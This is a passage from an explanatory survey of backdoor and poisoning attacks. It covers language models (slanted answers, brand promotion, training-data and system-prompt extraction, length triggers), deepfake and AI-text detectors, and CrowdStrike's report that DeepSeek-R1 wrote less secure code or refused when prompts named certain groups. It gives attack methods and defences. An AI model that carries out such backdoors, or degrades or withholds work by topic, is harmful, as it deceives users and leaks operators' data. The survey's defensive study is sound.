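| Mistral (7 billion) | 46% / 94% | 61% / 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 31% / 95% | 13% / 63% |

McDonald's is an obvious answer to a question about fast food, and an untampered Llama model named it 33 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, ten poisoned examples added about 27 percentage points in the first column, and 200 added about 63. The paper's abstract reports success rates above 90 per cent, but Qwen reached only 63 per cent with the false claim.

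The attack also worked on GPT-4o, a commercial model whose weights the researchers could not access. After they fine-tuned it on 200 poisoned examples through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, it recommended McDonald's almost every time.

Hand-made triggers, such as an odd word inserted into the question, achieved similar success rates, but the agent's phrases were much harder to spot. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to pick out poisoned prompts, it caught nearly all of those with odd words and only 5 to 8 per cent of those the agent had written. A question about fast food that contains the words "fast food" looks normal, so a developer would have to examine many answers together to notice that one brand comes up too often.

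The researchers then tried four ways of removing the backdoor from the Llama model trained on 200 poisoned examples. Further training on 200 clean examples reduced the rate at which it recommended McDonald's from 96 to 73 per cent, and deleting the half of its weights that seemed least important reduced it to 71. CleanGen, which looks for suspicious words as the model writes, left the rate at 76 per cent. CROW, which trains the model's layers to behave more consistently with one another, left it at 90. All four rates are far above the untampered model's 33 per cent.

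Li and colleagues conclude that the agent's backdoors are harder to remove than hand-made ones, but their figures clearly support this only for the removal method CROW. After training on clean examples, for instance, models with hand-made triggers still named McDonald's 71 to 79 per cent of the time.

A third task produced a much weaker backdoor. The researchers tried to make a model trained to review research papers recommend acceptance whenever a paper contained a certain sentence praising the paper. This worked on 8 per cent of papers when 10 per cent of the training examples were poisoned, and on 56 per cent when half were. Training on fresh, honest reviews removed the backdoor completely. The researchers suspect that one sentence has little influence in a text as long as a research paper.

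### False content without a trigger

A model may make a false claim because it has a backdoor or because it learned something untrue. A tester can distinguish these by asking for the same fact with and without the suspected trigger. If a model calls McDonald's an AI company only when the question mentions AI companies, the trigger is causing the claim. If it also does so when asked what McDonald's sells, it has learned something untrue. Li and colleagues measured ordinary performance with general questions, which don't distinguish the two causes.

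In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied false content that needs no trigger. They planted misinformation about some medical concepts in The Pile, a popular public dataset for training language models, and left other concepts alone as controls. According to a summary by AHRQ PSNet, a US government website on patient safety, even a small amount of misinformation produced models that could endanger patients.

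An attacker can also insert falsehoods directly into a model's weights. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers altered 1.1 per cent of a model's weights to make it repeat 1,025 false biomedical claims. The model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks.

Anyone who asks about the subject gets falsehoods of this kind, which also makes them easier to find. A doctor who knows the right answer can ask the question and see the error without guessing a trigger phrase. Alber and colleagues propose automating this check by comparing a model's statements with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships between medical concepts. Because the method examines the output, in principle it would also catch a triggered falsehood when one appeared. It would be little use against a slanted opinion, which may contain no false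 statements.

The slant against Biden is a borderline case of a backdoor. One could say that the training has made the model negative about him in general, which shows only when he comes up. Yan and colleagues concede in a footnote that their attack is, strictly speaking, "targeted poisoning", because the trigger is part of what the user is asking about. It still resembles a backdoor in that an attacker chose both the condition and the behaviour, and the model's other behaviour is unchanged. The Python experiment fits the definition better, since nothing about a programming problem calls for the extra line.

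### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

In the experiments so far, the researchers had planted the backdoors themselves. *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the US security company CrowdStrike, reports a similar-looking effect in a model that the testers had not helped train. CrowdStrike tested DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It ran the weights directly, so filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

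The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks in ten areas of security, such as databases and cryptography. They varied the system prompt, the standing instruction that tells a model what role to play, by adding who the code was for. One version mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. Others mentioned Taiwan, Uyghurs, the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong or an ordinary hospital. None of these details was relevant to the programming task. The researchers ran each task five times with each of the 121 versions of the system prompt, which makes 30,250 prompts per model.

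Without any such addition, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19 per cent of the time. For the control system in Tibet, the rate was 27.2 per cent. This is a difference of 8.2 percentage points, which CrowdStrike describes in relative terms as an increase of almost 50 per cent. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 per cent of cases. Sometimes it produced a detailed plan in its reasoning and then declined in the final answer. CrowdStrike ran the model without outside filters, so this behaviour must come from the weights.

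A language model scored each piece of code from 1 (exceptionally secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). A person scored 85 of the responses independently, and the automatic judge identified vulnerable code with 91 per cent accuracy. CrowdStrike doesn't report whether the judge's errors were equally common with and without the sensitive words. If they were, they would obscure a real difference but wouldn't create a false one.

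Although the test used 30,250 prompts, each wording produced only 250 responses. If the 27.2 per cent comes from a single wording, it represents 68 vulnerable responses, compared with 47 or 48 in a baseline of the same size. A simple calculation that treats all responses as independent suggests that chance alone would produce a gap that large about 3 per cent of the time. With 120 wordings to compare with the baseline, a few such gaps could easily arise by chance. CrowdStrike states that mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet had statistically significant effects. Pooling all the wordings that mention Tibet would give a much firmer test, but CrowdStrike does not publish the pooled rates or the tests it used.

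Press reports of CrowdStrike's first results, from September 2025, give somewhat different numbers. The Decoder's *Deepseek outputs weaker code on Falun Gong, Tibet, and Taiwan queries* puts the baseline at about 23 per cent. This is four percentage points above the November figure, a gap half the size of the reported Tibet effect. Tom's Hardware's *China foes get worse results using DeepSeek, research suggests* reports that code for the Islamic State was flawed in 42.1 per cent of cases, a far larger increase over the baseline than for Tibet.

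CrowdStrike's report includes no reply from DeepSeek, and the evidence for the effect still seems to come only from CrowdStrike. Other research has shown that seemingly irrelevant changes to a prompt can affect how secure the resulting code is. *The Language of Security* (2026) removed one grammatical part at a time from programming requests and found that this significantly changed how often open models wrote insecure code. *A.S.E 2.0* (2026) warns that security-themed text unrelated to the task may alter the code by itself. An effect of a few percentage points could therefore arise without deliberate sabotage.

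### A planted trigger or a side effect?

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 specifically to write insecure code. Chinese regulations require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and CrowdStrike suggests that training R1 to comply taught it to associate certain names with something bad. This association may then have affected the code it wrote. That would be emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow behaviour makes a model behave badly in other areas. CrowdStrike says it lacks the information to establish the cause.

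TechSpot's *DeepSeek AI's code quality depends on who it's for* mentions two other explanations, deliberate sabotage and the possibility that training code from places like Tibet is of lower quality. The second could also explain why the code intended for the United States was the most secure. The Washington think tank FDD (2025) treats the finding as a sign that Chinese open models pose growing threats of influence and espionage.

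One way to help distinguish sabotage from a side effect is to check whether the flaws follow a consistent pattern. A saboteur would want a flaw that is easy to find later and exploit, such as the identical line that Yan and colleagues' model inserted every time. R1's mistakes varied. In one example, written for a financial institution in Tibet, it put secret values directly into the code and handled user data insecurely. The result wasn't valid PHP, the language it was supposed to use, so it wouldn't run and would be of no use to a spy. In another test, R1 built a Uyghur community website with an admin panel that was open to everyone, which would be useful to an attacker but is also a common beginner's mistake.

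The highest reported rate of poor code was for the Islamic State, which governments around the world treat as an enemy and most chatbots learn to avoid. If DeepSeek had planted triggers against Beijing's political opponents, those groups would probably have received the worst code. R1 also refused requests from the Islamic State and Falun Gong particularly often. A general tendency to avoid certain groups would explain both the refusals and the poor code.

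The size of the effect is weaker evidence of whether it was deliberate. Yan and colleagues' Python payload went from appearing in no answers to 39.6 per cent of them, while R1 wrote a fair amount of vulnerable code with or without the trigger. But a careful attacker might prefer a weak effect that nobody notices, and Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment showed that deliberate training can make a model write insecure code when it sees a trigger.

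CrowdStrike's list of places can't rule out poor training data as the explanation, because it includes no small, politically neutral region with few programmers. If R1's code for such a region were as bad as its code for Tibet, politics would explain little of the problem. Anyone with enough computing power can run R1 to test this.

A more direct test would be to train a clean open model to follow the party line on political questions, using training data that contains no code. If the model then wrote less secure code for prompts that mention Tibet, that would show the side effect is possible. DeepSeek itself could compare versions of R1 from before and after its political training, or search the training data for examples that pair sensitive names with insecure code. Such examples would be the best evidence of sabotage, but nobody has produced any.

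A side effect is the more likely explanation on the published evidence, but the case for it is indirect and the effect needs independent replication. NIST's definition of a backdoor requires an adversary who selected the behaviour, and CrowdStrike found no evidence of one.

### Who benefits from a topic trigger

| | Slanted answers (Yan and colleagues) | Brand recommendations (Li and colleagues) | Insecure code from R1 (CrowdStrike) |
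|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | Someone who supplies training examples | Someone who supplies training examples | Probably nobody |
| Where? | Instruction-tuning data | Fine-tuning data | The weights, at an unknown stage of training |
| Who supplies the trigger? | Users who ask about the topic | Users who ask about fast food | Developers who describe their organisation or customers |
| What is gained? | Influence over opinions | Free advertising | Nothing clear, though anyone who finds a flaw can exploit it |

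In the peer-review task, unlike the attacks in the first two columns, a paper's author puts the trigger in the text and benefits from that paper's review. Ordinary words can also trigger data theft, as in the Back-Reveal experiment, where they make an assistant send out stored data.

An organisation worried about planted or accidental triggers can start by running the same requests with and without the words it uses most: its own name, location, products and customers. This takes far less effort than searching trillions of random phrases. CrowdStrike advises companies to test a model in the setting where they intend to use it, because general benchmarks are not enough. A few questions can reveal a strong slant. If a model answers negatively 44.5 per cent of the time, ten independent questions have about a 0.3 per cent chance of producing no negative answer. A smaller difference, such as the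 one CrowdStrike reports between 19 and 27.2 per cent, requires about 400 responses with the words and 400 without for an 80 per cent chance of detection.

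## Detectors of AI-made text and images that a trigger switches off

Schools, employers and online platforms use detectors to tell AI-made text and images from genuine ones. A detector is a classifier that takes an input, such as an essay or a picture of a face, and returns a label, such as "human" or "machine". A backdoor lets an attacker choose when the detector returns the wrong label.

A claim that someone has bypassed AI detection can mean one of three things. The detector may have a backdoor that makes it pass anything containing the trigger. The model that writes the text may have a backdoor that makes it switch to a less detectable style when triggered. Or someone may have reworded a text until an untampered detector misclassified it. Researchers have demonstrated backdoored detectors for images, but for text nearly all the evidence concerns rewording.

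### Evasion without a backdoor

The simplest way to evade a detector is to make small changes to a machine-written text. *Mutation-Based Adversarial Attacks on Neural Text Detectors* (2023) used this approach against a detector that OpenAI had released. Later methods rewrite whole passages. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) describes one that uses a detector to guide the rewriting. The result was harder to catch for all eight detectors in the study, whichever one had served as the guide. Ready-made tools can also reword AI text. *DAMAGE* (2025) examined 19 of them and found that many detectors failed on the tools' output.

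Some machine-written text passes as human without any rewriting. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested the commercial detectors GPTZero and Pangram on text from base models, which have been pretrained but not instruction-tuned. The detectors often rated this text as overwhelmingly human, but not text from the same models after instruction tuning.

Detectors can catch up with evasion techniques. The *DAMAGE* researchers trained a detector on reworded text, and it also recognised the output of tools that were not in its training data. Shill (2026), in *Attacking Only Half the Data*, tested nine detectors and found that DIPPER, a well-known paraphrasing model, no longer gets past most of them. However, some of the apparent robustness is misleading. When Shill inserted invisible characters into human writing, detectors flagged up to 98 per cent of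 it as machine-made, because they had learned to treat odd characters as a sign of machine-made text.

One can distinguish evasion from a backdoor by running the same altered text through a second detector trained on data from a different source. Rewording that fools the first detector may well fool the second too, as it did in *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, but a backdoor trigger should work only on detectors trained on the poisoned data.

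### A passcode for deepfakes

In *Where the Devil Hides*, Yuan, Dong and Li (2025) planted backdoors in deepfake detectors, which judge whether a picture shows a real face or an AI-made one. Developers usually train these detectors on image collections that others have compiled. In the paper's threat model, the attacker supplies such a collection and can change its pictures and labels, but knows nothing about the detector or how its developer will train it.

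The trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture. A separate neural network computes it from the picture and a secret passcode, so the pattern differs from one picture to the next. The passcode has 100 binary digits, so a defender who obtained this network would still have to find the right passcode among about 10³⁰ possibilities. The researchers also put patterns from other passcodes on many training pictures and left their labels correct, so that only the secret passcode would activate the backdoor. The decoy phrases in Khilar's experiment serve the same purpose.

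Yuan and colleagues tested two forms of poisoning that work in opposite directions. In the dirty-label form, they put the pattern on real faces and labelled them fake. The trained detectors then classified 98.8 to 100 per cent of real faces with the pattern as fake. This could help someone discredit an authentic photograph, but it would not get a deepfake accepted as real.

In the clean-label form, they again put the pattern on real faces but kept the correct label, "real". The finished detectors then classified fakes that carried the pattern as real. Checking the labels does not reveal this attack, but the backdoor is harder to plant because a detector can learn to recognise real faces without using the pattern. The researchers therefore designed the pattern to make real faces look fake to an existing detector, so that the pattern became the better clue to the label. This raised the success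 rate from 84–87 per cent to 96–98 per cent.

The table gives the clean-label results on FaceForensics++, a standard collection from which the researchers took 10,000 real and 10,000 fake faces. The first four detectors are general image networks, and the other four are specialised deepfake detectors.

| Detector | Accuracy on ordinary pictures, clean → backdoored | Fakes accepted, right passcode | Fakes accepted, similar but wrong passcode |
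|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 97.3% → 98.1% | 90.9% | 1.8% |
| EfficientNet-b4 | 97.3% → 98.9% | 96.5% | 0.2% |
| MobileNet | 97.5% → 96.3% | 95.8% | 1.8% |
| DenseNet | 96.3% → 97.8% | 93.0% | 6.2% |
| F3Net | 98.0% → 98.2% | 97.7% | 0.4% |
| SRM | 98.6% → 97.9% | 90.1% | 6.4% |
| NPR | 96.3% → 96.5% | 97.4% | 0.0% |
| FG | 98.5% → 98.3% | 97.5% | 4.4% |

Five of the eight detectors scored slightly higher with the backdoor than without it, and the largest drop in accuracy among the others was just over one percentage point.

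Yuan and colleagues give the poisoned share as 5 per cent because they poisoned a tenth of the real faces, which make up half the collection. But they also put decoy patterns on half of the fake faces, so the supplier has to alter about 30 per cent of the collection. The attack still worked with decoys on only a fifth of the fakes, which lowers the total to about 15 per cent. Someone who runs a dataset can easily alter that many images, but an outsider who slips in a few pictures can't, so the threat is much narrower than that of the 250-document attack.

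The attack also succeeded 90 to 100 per cent of the time on detectors trained and tested on two other collections, Celeb-DF and DFDC. In a further test, detectors trained on FaceForensics++ judged faces from these collections, and the attack succeeded 88 to 100 per cent of the time. This is much weaker evidence that the attack works, because even without a backdoor the detectors were right only 48 to 62 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. Many fakes may therefore have passed without any trigger.

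Because the researchers designed the pattern to fool an existing detector, some of its success might be ordinary evasion. They checked this indirectly by varying the poisoned share from 0 to 20 per cent. The success rate rose quickly as the share increased to 5 per cent and then levelled off, so the poisoning clearly contributes.

Across four detectors, the new method succeeded 97.3 per cent of the time on average, compared with 96.0 per cent for an older method that blends a visible second image into the face. The simple kind of trigger that Gu and colleagues used on traffic signs reached only 65.7 per cent. An earlier clean-label attack on face-forgery detectors, introduced in *Poisoned Forgery Face* (2024), averaged 92.1 per cent but left a visible grid on the pictures. The new method's main advance is therefore in concealment. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection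 Methods* (2025) reports a similar attack on systems that check whether a camera is looking at a live person, though some resisted it better than others.

### Repair and blurring

Yuan and colleagues tried four standard repairs on a deepfake detector with a clean-label backdoor that succeeded 96.6 per cent of the time. After further training on clean pictures, the success rate was 98.7 per cent. Removing 99 per cent of the units in one late layer and then retraining lowered it to 89.0 per cent. Using a retrained copy of the detector as a teacher lowered it to 94.5 per cent. Isolating suspicious training examples and making the detector unlearn them lowered it the most, to 84.2 per cent. No repair brought the dirty-label version of the backdoor below 98 per cent. The researchers suggest that these repairs, developed for general image classification, suit deepfake detection poorly.

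Blurring the picture worked much better. In tests on F3Net, the attack's success rate fell rapidly as the blur increased, and the strongest blur made the trigger almost useless. Noise, cropping and compression had little effect. Resistance to compression matters to an attacker because many websites compress uploaded pictures.

Yuan and colleagues doubt that anyone would blur pictures heavily, because it spoils the faces. But a platform could blur a copy, run the detector on both versions and publish the sharp one. If the verdict changed from "real" to "fake" after blurring, that would be a reason to look more closely. Blurring also removes some of the fine traces that detectors depend on, so the platform would first have to measure how often the verdict changes for harmless pictures.

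### Could the same happen to an AI-text detector?

A trained AI-text detector is a text classifier, and there is plenty of evidence that word triggers work on text classifiers. OpenAI built an early detector by fine-tuning RoBERTa, a general language model, to separate human writing from the output of GPT-2. Researchers have repeatedly planted backdoors in RoBERTa and its close relative BERT through the same kind of fine-tuning, using film reviews or online comments as the training texts.

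Rare words like Kurita and colleagues' also worked almost every time in later tests in *Backdoor NLP Models via AI-Generated Text* (Du, Ju and colleagues, 2024) and *ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023). *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (You and Lowd, 2025) instead used a casual turn of phrase, with correctly labelled examples. With 5 per cent of the film reviews poisoned, the attack had a success rate of 97.3 per cent.

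An attacker could try this on an AI-text detector by supplying texts that contain the trigger and are labelled "human". The detector might then treat the trigger as a sign of human authorship and pass any machine-written essay that includes it.

No published experiment seems to have built a detector that a trigger switches off, so the claim that this is possible rests on inference from other classifiers. *Fight Poison with Poison* (2026) does not test such an attack despite its title, because its attacker can only send texts to a detector and see the resulting labels. The inference is strong for a detector trained on a downloaded dataset. It is weaker for commercial products, whose makers can generate the machine-written half of the data themselves and choose the human-written half from old or trusted sources. An experiment with an open detector would need few resources and could show whether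 the attack works at all.

There is also no known demonstration of a generator that writes less detectable text when triggered, though its components have been shown separately. Yan and colleagues taught a model to follow a hidden instruction whenever a topic came up, and Xu and colleagues found a style that commercial detectors often take for human. But someone who controls a model can train it to write that way all the time, as Xu and colleagues did when they turned a base model into a paraphraser. A trigger would be useful only in a model that other people run and check, because they might notice a permanent change of style.

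### AI-written style as the trigger

A classifier can also learn to treat machine-written prose itself as the trigger. Du and colleagues showed this with classifiers for sentiment, toxic comments and news topics, none of which are meant to detect AI text. They had GPT-2 continue each short text, or had another model paraphrase longer ones, and gave the results false labels. If the false label is "harmless", an abusive comment gets through the filter once a language model has extended it.

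The attacker could publish a poisoned dataset, a finished classifier, or a general language model for others to fine-tune. When the attacker published only the dataset, continuations produced the false label 96.6 to 100 per cent of the time, depending on the task and classifier. Clean accuracy fell by at most three percentage points. When the attacker published a general BERT model that was then fine-tuned, the success rates were 97.8 and 96.2 per cent on the two tasks tested.

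Style alone may not have caused these results. A continuation can add up to 60 tokens to a one-sentence review, so the classifier may have responded to the extra text. In some versions, the researchers also steered the continuations towards toxic language. Paraphrases are better evidence of style's effect because they add no new passage, but they required poisoning about 40 per cent of the data, compared with about 5 per cent for continuations. They also failed entirely when the attacker published only the general model.

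*ChatGPT as an Attack Tool* supports the idea that rewriting alone can trigger a backdoor. With about 15 per cent of the training data poisoned, text rewritten by ChatGPT triggered the backdoor 97.35 per cent of the time on average. The rate was lowest for single-sentence film reviews, at 90 per cent, probably because a short sentence leaves too little room for a recognisable style. After further training on clean data, the rate fell to 56 per cent for those reviews but was still 96.5 per cent for long restaurant and business reviews.

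The trigger is also hard to filter out. Onion, a defence that deletes words that make a text improbable, cut the average success rate of an odd-word trigger in BERT to 60 per cent, but the continuations used by Du and colleagues still averaged 97 per cent. Du and colleagues suggest screening training data or incoming text with AI-text detectors, although they doubt that detectors are reliable enough. The findings on base models somewhat support that doubt.

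When *Hidden Backdoors in Human-Centric Language Models* (2021) used differences between natural and machine-written text as a trigger, few people outside research wrote with language models. Now many do, and a customer who asks a chatbot to polish a complaint could set off such a backdoor by accident. How often this happened would depend on how closely the chatbot resembled the model that wrote the poisoned training text, because different models leave different traces in their writing.

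### Selling the trigger

| | Deepfake detector (Yuan and colleagues) | AI-text detector (inference only) | Classifier triggered by AI style (Du and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who plants it? | The supplier of the training pictures | The supplier of training texts or of a pretrained model | The publisher of a dataset, a classifier or a pretrained model |
| Where? | Training pictures | Training texts or weights | Training texts or weights |
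| Who supplies the trigger? | The attacker or a paying customer, in the picture | The person who submits the text | The attacker, or anyone who writes with a similar model |
| What is gained? | Fakes pass as real, or real pictures as fake | Machine-written work passes as human | A label of the attacker's choice |

Yuan and colleagues point out that a dataset supplier could sell triggers to people who want to get deepfakes past a detector, and so avoid blame for how the triggers are used. The supplier could hand over the passcode and the network that generates the pattern, or keep both and add the pattern to customers' pictures for a fee. Keeping both would be safer for the business, because a customer who had the passcode could resell it, and a detector's owner who bought it could train the detector to ignore the pattern.

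One poisoned dataset could serve many customers, since all eight types of detector learned the backdoor. The seller would still need to know which deployed detectors were trained on it, and companies rarely publish this. For text, the seller would also compete with rewording tools, which need no access to training data, so a trigger would be worth paying for mainly where those tools had stopped working.

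## Models that recite private text when triggered

A backdoor can also make a language model repeat private text. The model may have memorised examples from a company's fine-tuning data, and every input contains the conversation so far and the operator's system prompt, which users normally can't see. If the model leaks this text in its answer, the attacker needs no tool but must be able to read the answer.

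Models leak some training text without any backdoor. *On the Privacy of LLMs* reports tests on seven open models whose training data included emails from the US energy company Enron. The largest model, with 6 billion parameters, wrote an average of 374 real addresses when prompted 5,000 times with blank email headers. Most of the leaked addresses had appeared many times in the data. Across all tests, the models reproduced about a quarter of the addresses that occurred 50 times or more, but only 3 of the 1,806 that occurred once. An attacker who wants most of a company's dataset needs a more effective method.

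### Recovering a company's training queries

Many companies download an open-weight model and fine-tune it on their own examples. *Be Careful When Fine-tuning On Open-Source LLMs* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) showed how the original model's publisher could later recover much of this data. The publisher plants a backdoor before release, waits for a company to build a product on the model, and then sends the product requests like any other customer. The publisher doesn't need access to the company's files or the fine-tuned weights.

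Each fine-tuning example pairs a query with the answer the company wants. The attack recovers the queries, which are often more valuable than the answers. Anyone with a good query can get an answer from another strong model, but the queries may come from real customers or from experts whose time is expensive.

The attack's success depends on how the company fine-tunes the model. The training penalty covers the tokens of the answer, and the company can also include the tokens of the query. If it does, the model learns to predict the queries and memorises many of them word for word. The researchers used a version of TRL, a popular training library from Hugging Face, that included the query by default. The memorised queries are normally hard to extract, because the model has learned them as text that a user writes, and an outsider sees only what the model writes as the assistant.

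The backdoor removes this obstacle. The publisher adds training examples in which a special instruction names a word, and the target output is a query from the publisher's own dataset that begins with that word. If no query begins with it, the target is a refusal. The model learns to respond to the instruction with whatever queries it has trained on, so after the company fine-tunes the model, the same instruction produces the company's queries. Zhang and colleagues checked this explanation for queries that begin with "Please". They compared the words that followed "Please" in the model's answers with the words it had learned to predict in users' queries. The divergence between the two, which is zero when they match exactly, was 0.61 without the backdoor and 0.11 with it.

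Some versions of the attack added reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model according to how closely its output matched a real query:

reward = 2|*p*| / (|*x*| + |*r*|).

Here |*x*| is the length of the real query in tokens, |*r*| is the length of the output, and |*p*| is the number of tokens they share from the start. A perfect copy scores 1. If a 20-token output matches only the first 10 tokens of a 20-token query, it scores 0.5. The researchers also used this score, which they call the match ratio, to measure leakage.

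They tested four models on 5,000 examples from each of two public datasets, which stood in for a company's private data. One, Dolly, contained general instructions, and the other also contained questions about finance. More than 99 per cent of these queries were absent from the publisher's dataset. The table shows match ratios for Dolly, with ten attempts for each opening word and without the reinforcement learning stage.

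| Model | Average match, clean → backdoored | Best of ten, clean → backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 11.6% → 25.3% | 23.5% → 49.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7 billion) | 13.4% → 29.8% | 27.4% → 63.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 14.4% → 43.3% | 29.8% → 81.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 (32 billion) | 18.7% → 49.2% | 33.0% → 81.3% |

Within each family, the larger model leaked more. The backdoor barely changed scores on a general knowledge test and slightly raised scores on an instruction-following test.

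A real attacker wouldn't know how the company's queries begin, but could guess. Of the Dolly queries, 88.5 per cent began with one of the 50 most common opening words in public datasets, as did 96.4 per cent of the finance queries. Using such guesses, the researchers recovered up to 76.3 per cent of the 5,000 queries word for word. When they assumed that the attacker knew every opening word and how many queries began with it, the figure rose to 94.9 per cent.

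Both results took many requests. The guessing attack drew 2,000 answers for each opening word it kept, or up to 100,000 for 50 words. The 94.9 per cent figure required 200 answers per training query, a million in all. Limiting requests per customer would slow the attack considerably, and so many similar requests would stand out in a service's logs. But the backdoored 7-billion-parameter model still revealed 39.6 per cent of the queries with only 15,000 requests.

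The attacker also can't be sure which outputs are genuine. In one of the Enron tests, a model wrote an average of 1,632 different email addresses, of which only 27 matched its training data. Zhang and colleagues treat repetition as a sign that an output is genuine, since a memorised query is more likely than an invented one to come up again.

They also report success on a third dataset, of mathematics problems, but the results in the table are identical to the finance results, which looks like a copying error. The attack did work on mathematics problems in a separate test, which was part of their work on defences.

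The attacker must also know which products use the backdoored model. Companies often disclose this. To identify the model when they don't, the researchers planted a second backdoor that makes it answer a meaningless question with a specific meaningless answer. The two models they tested gave this answer 99 and 81 per cent of the time, while models without the second backdoor never did.

### A simple defence in an appendix

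A company that suspects its model has a backdoor could ask it to repeat its training queries and check whether it repeats unusually many. This worked when the trigger was an instruction in plain English. A differently worded request recovered 26.7 per cent of the queries, compared with 4.6 per cent from an untampered model. But when the trigger was a string of nonsense, the plain English request recovered only 6.2 per cent, while the trigger recovered 35.9 per cent.

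More fine-tuning made the leak worse, because the model memorised the company's data more thoroughly. Adding 1,000 examples of safety training made one model refuse somewhat more often, but the attacker could ask again and discard the refusals.

Differential privacy, a training method that limits the influence of any single example and adds random noise, almost eliminated the leak. In the test with mathematics problems, it cut the average match ratio from 50.9 per cent to about 1 per cent. But the model's accuracy also fell, from 14.0 per cent to between 1.2 and 4.6 per cent, so it learned hardly any of what the fine-tuning was meant to teach.

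The paper's abstract states that none of the defences was satisfactory, but an appendix describes a much simpler one. When the researchers applied the training penalty only to the answers and not to the queries, the average match ratio fell from 29.8 to 5.2 per cent, below the 13.4 per cent of an untampered model trained in the usual way. They don't report whether this makes the finished model worse. It also doesn't stop a model from memorising the answers, which they did not try to extract. Still, a company that fine-tunes a downloaded model can often change this setting easily, and on this evidence it should do so unless it has a good reason to train on the queries.

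### The forerunner: traps in the weights

An earlier attack stored training examples directly in the weights. Feng and Tramèr (2024), in *Privacy Backdoors*, altered individual neurons in a pretrained model so that each would capture one example. A neuron multiplies its input *x* by its weights *w*, adds a constant *b* and passes on the result only if it is positive. The attacker sets *w* and *b* so that very few inputs activate the neuron. When an input does, the next training step subtracts some number *c* from *b* and *c* times the input from *w*. The attacker knows the original values and can compare them with those in the finished model:

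*x* = (*w* before − *w* after) / (*b* before − *b* after).

The same training step must also shut the neuron off so that later examples don't overwrite the first. The attacker therefore gives the neuron so much influence on the model's output that any input that activates it will probably get the wrong label. The resulting correction is large enough to keep the neuron inactive for the rest of training. The trigger is one of the victim's own training examples.

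Feng and Tramèr recovered dozens of training examples from image and text classifiers, including questions that were almost perfect except for some stray words. The backdoor lowered the models' accuracy, and the reported results cover only the runs in which fine-tuning did not break the model. The attacker must also be able to read the finished weights. An attacker who can only send inputs to the model could tell with certainty whether a particular example was in the training data, but could recover whole examples only from simple networks, using fewer than 10,000 queries per attack. The attack on chat models by Zhang and colleagues needs only the product's answers, though it can't guarantee recovery of any particular training query.

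A separate paper with the same main title, *Privacy Backdoors* (2024), describes a backdoor that reveals whether an example was in the training data. It recommends that publishers provide checksums, a kind of file fingerprint. These would expose an altered copy that a stranger uploads under a well-known model's name, but they would not help if the original publisher planted the backdoor.

### Private text in the prompt

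System prompts can contain business rules or other instructions a company doesn't want competitors to read, and applications often add customer records to the input. A model can reveal this text by copying it from the input, without having memorised it.

In an early example, *Data Stealing Attacks against Large Language Models via Backdooring* (2024), He, Hou and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to disclose personal details when a rare string appeared in the system prompt or the user's request. The attack succeeded 87.0 to 92.5 per cent of the time with the trigger and 1.0 to 6.0 per cent without it. For comparison, PLeak, which uses carefully designed prompts and needs no backdoor, succeeded 62.5 to 78.3 per cent of the time. Someone who can send requests to a model may therefore get much of what they want without a backdoor, and the backdoor mainly makes the theft more reliable.

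### Length as a trigger

The triggers so far have mostly been words, topics or visible patterns. In *MetaBackdoor*, Wen, Russinovich and colleagues at the Institute of Science Tokyo and Microsoft (2026) trained models to misbehave when an input reached a certain length in tokens, whatever it was about.

A language model can learn this condition because developers supply the position of each token. Without positions, attention, the model's main mechanism for relating tokens, would treat a sentence and a scrambled version of it alike. An attacker can use the position information to trigger the payload above a chosen length, within a range of lengths or at one exact length.

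The researchers first tested the attack on classification tasks, in which the payload was a fixed label. With 90 poisoned examples, the attack success rate averaged 91.43 per cent, and it approached 100 per cent when about 5 per cent of the training data was poisoned. In the news-sorting task, an untampered model gave the attacker's label about 25 per cent of the time, because that label was correct for a quarter of the articles. The 90-example figure applies only to classification, and the paper gives no corresponding minimum for leaking a system prompt.

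Long texts might differ from short ones in style or subject, so the researchers checked whether the model was responding to length itself. They used inputs of 30 to 60 tokens, well below the trigger length of 90, and changed the position numbers the model received without changing the words. Doubling the gaps between positions raised the share of inputs that got the attacker's label from 24.2 to 81.7 per cent, and tripling them raised it to 100 per cent. Adding the same number to every position had no effect. The model was therefore responding to the distances between tokens, which grow with the length of the text. This is strong evidence that a trigger doesn't have to be a phrase or anything else a reader could find in the words.

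To make a model disclose its system prompt, Wen and colleagues paired ten common system prompts with long, harmless requests and trained the model to answer with the system prompt. The trigger length was 64 tokens, about 50 English words. They then tested the model with system prompts that it had never seen:

| Length of request in tokens | Share of answers that disclosed the exact system prompt |
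|---|---|
| 60 | 15% |
| 61 | 35% |
| 63 | 55% |
| 65 | 75% |
| 66 | 95% |
| 67 and 68 | 100% |

The model had learned to copy whatever system prompt was in its input. It usually did so even when the prompt was a random string, though with more errors.

The table also shows that requests slightly below the trigger length often set off the backdoor. This happens because the model does not clearly distinguish neighbouring positions. In a real product, many ordinary requests are longer than 50 words, so customers would keep receiving the operator's instructions instead of an answer, and the operator would soon discover the problem.

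An attacker could avoid this by choosing a much greater length or a narrow range of lengths. The attacker could also require a rare word, a combination that Wen and colleagues tested on a classification task. At first the model relied mainly on the word and sometimes responded to it even in short inputs. Extra training examples close to the trigger length largely corrected this. A backdoor that requires both would rarely be triggered by accident, but the attacker would again have to supply a word.

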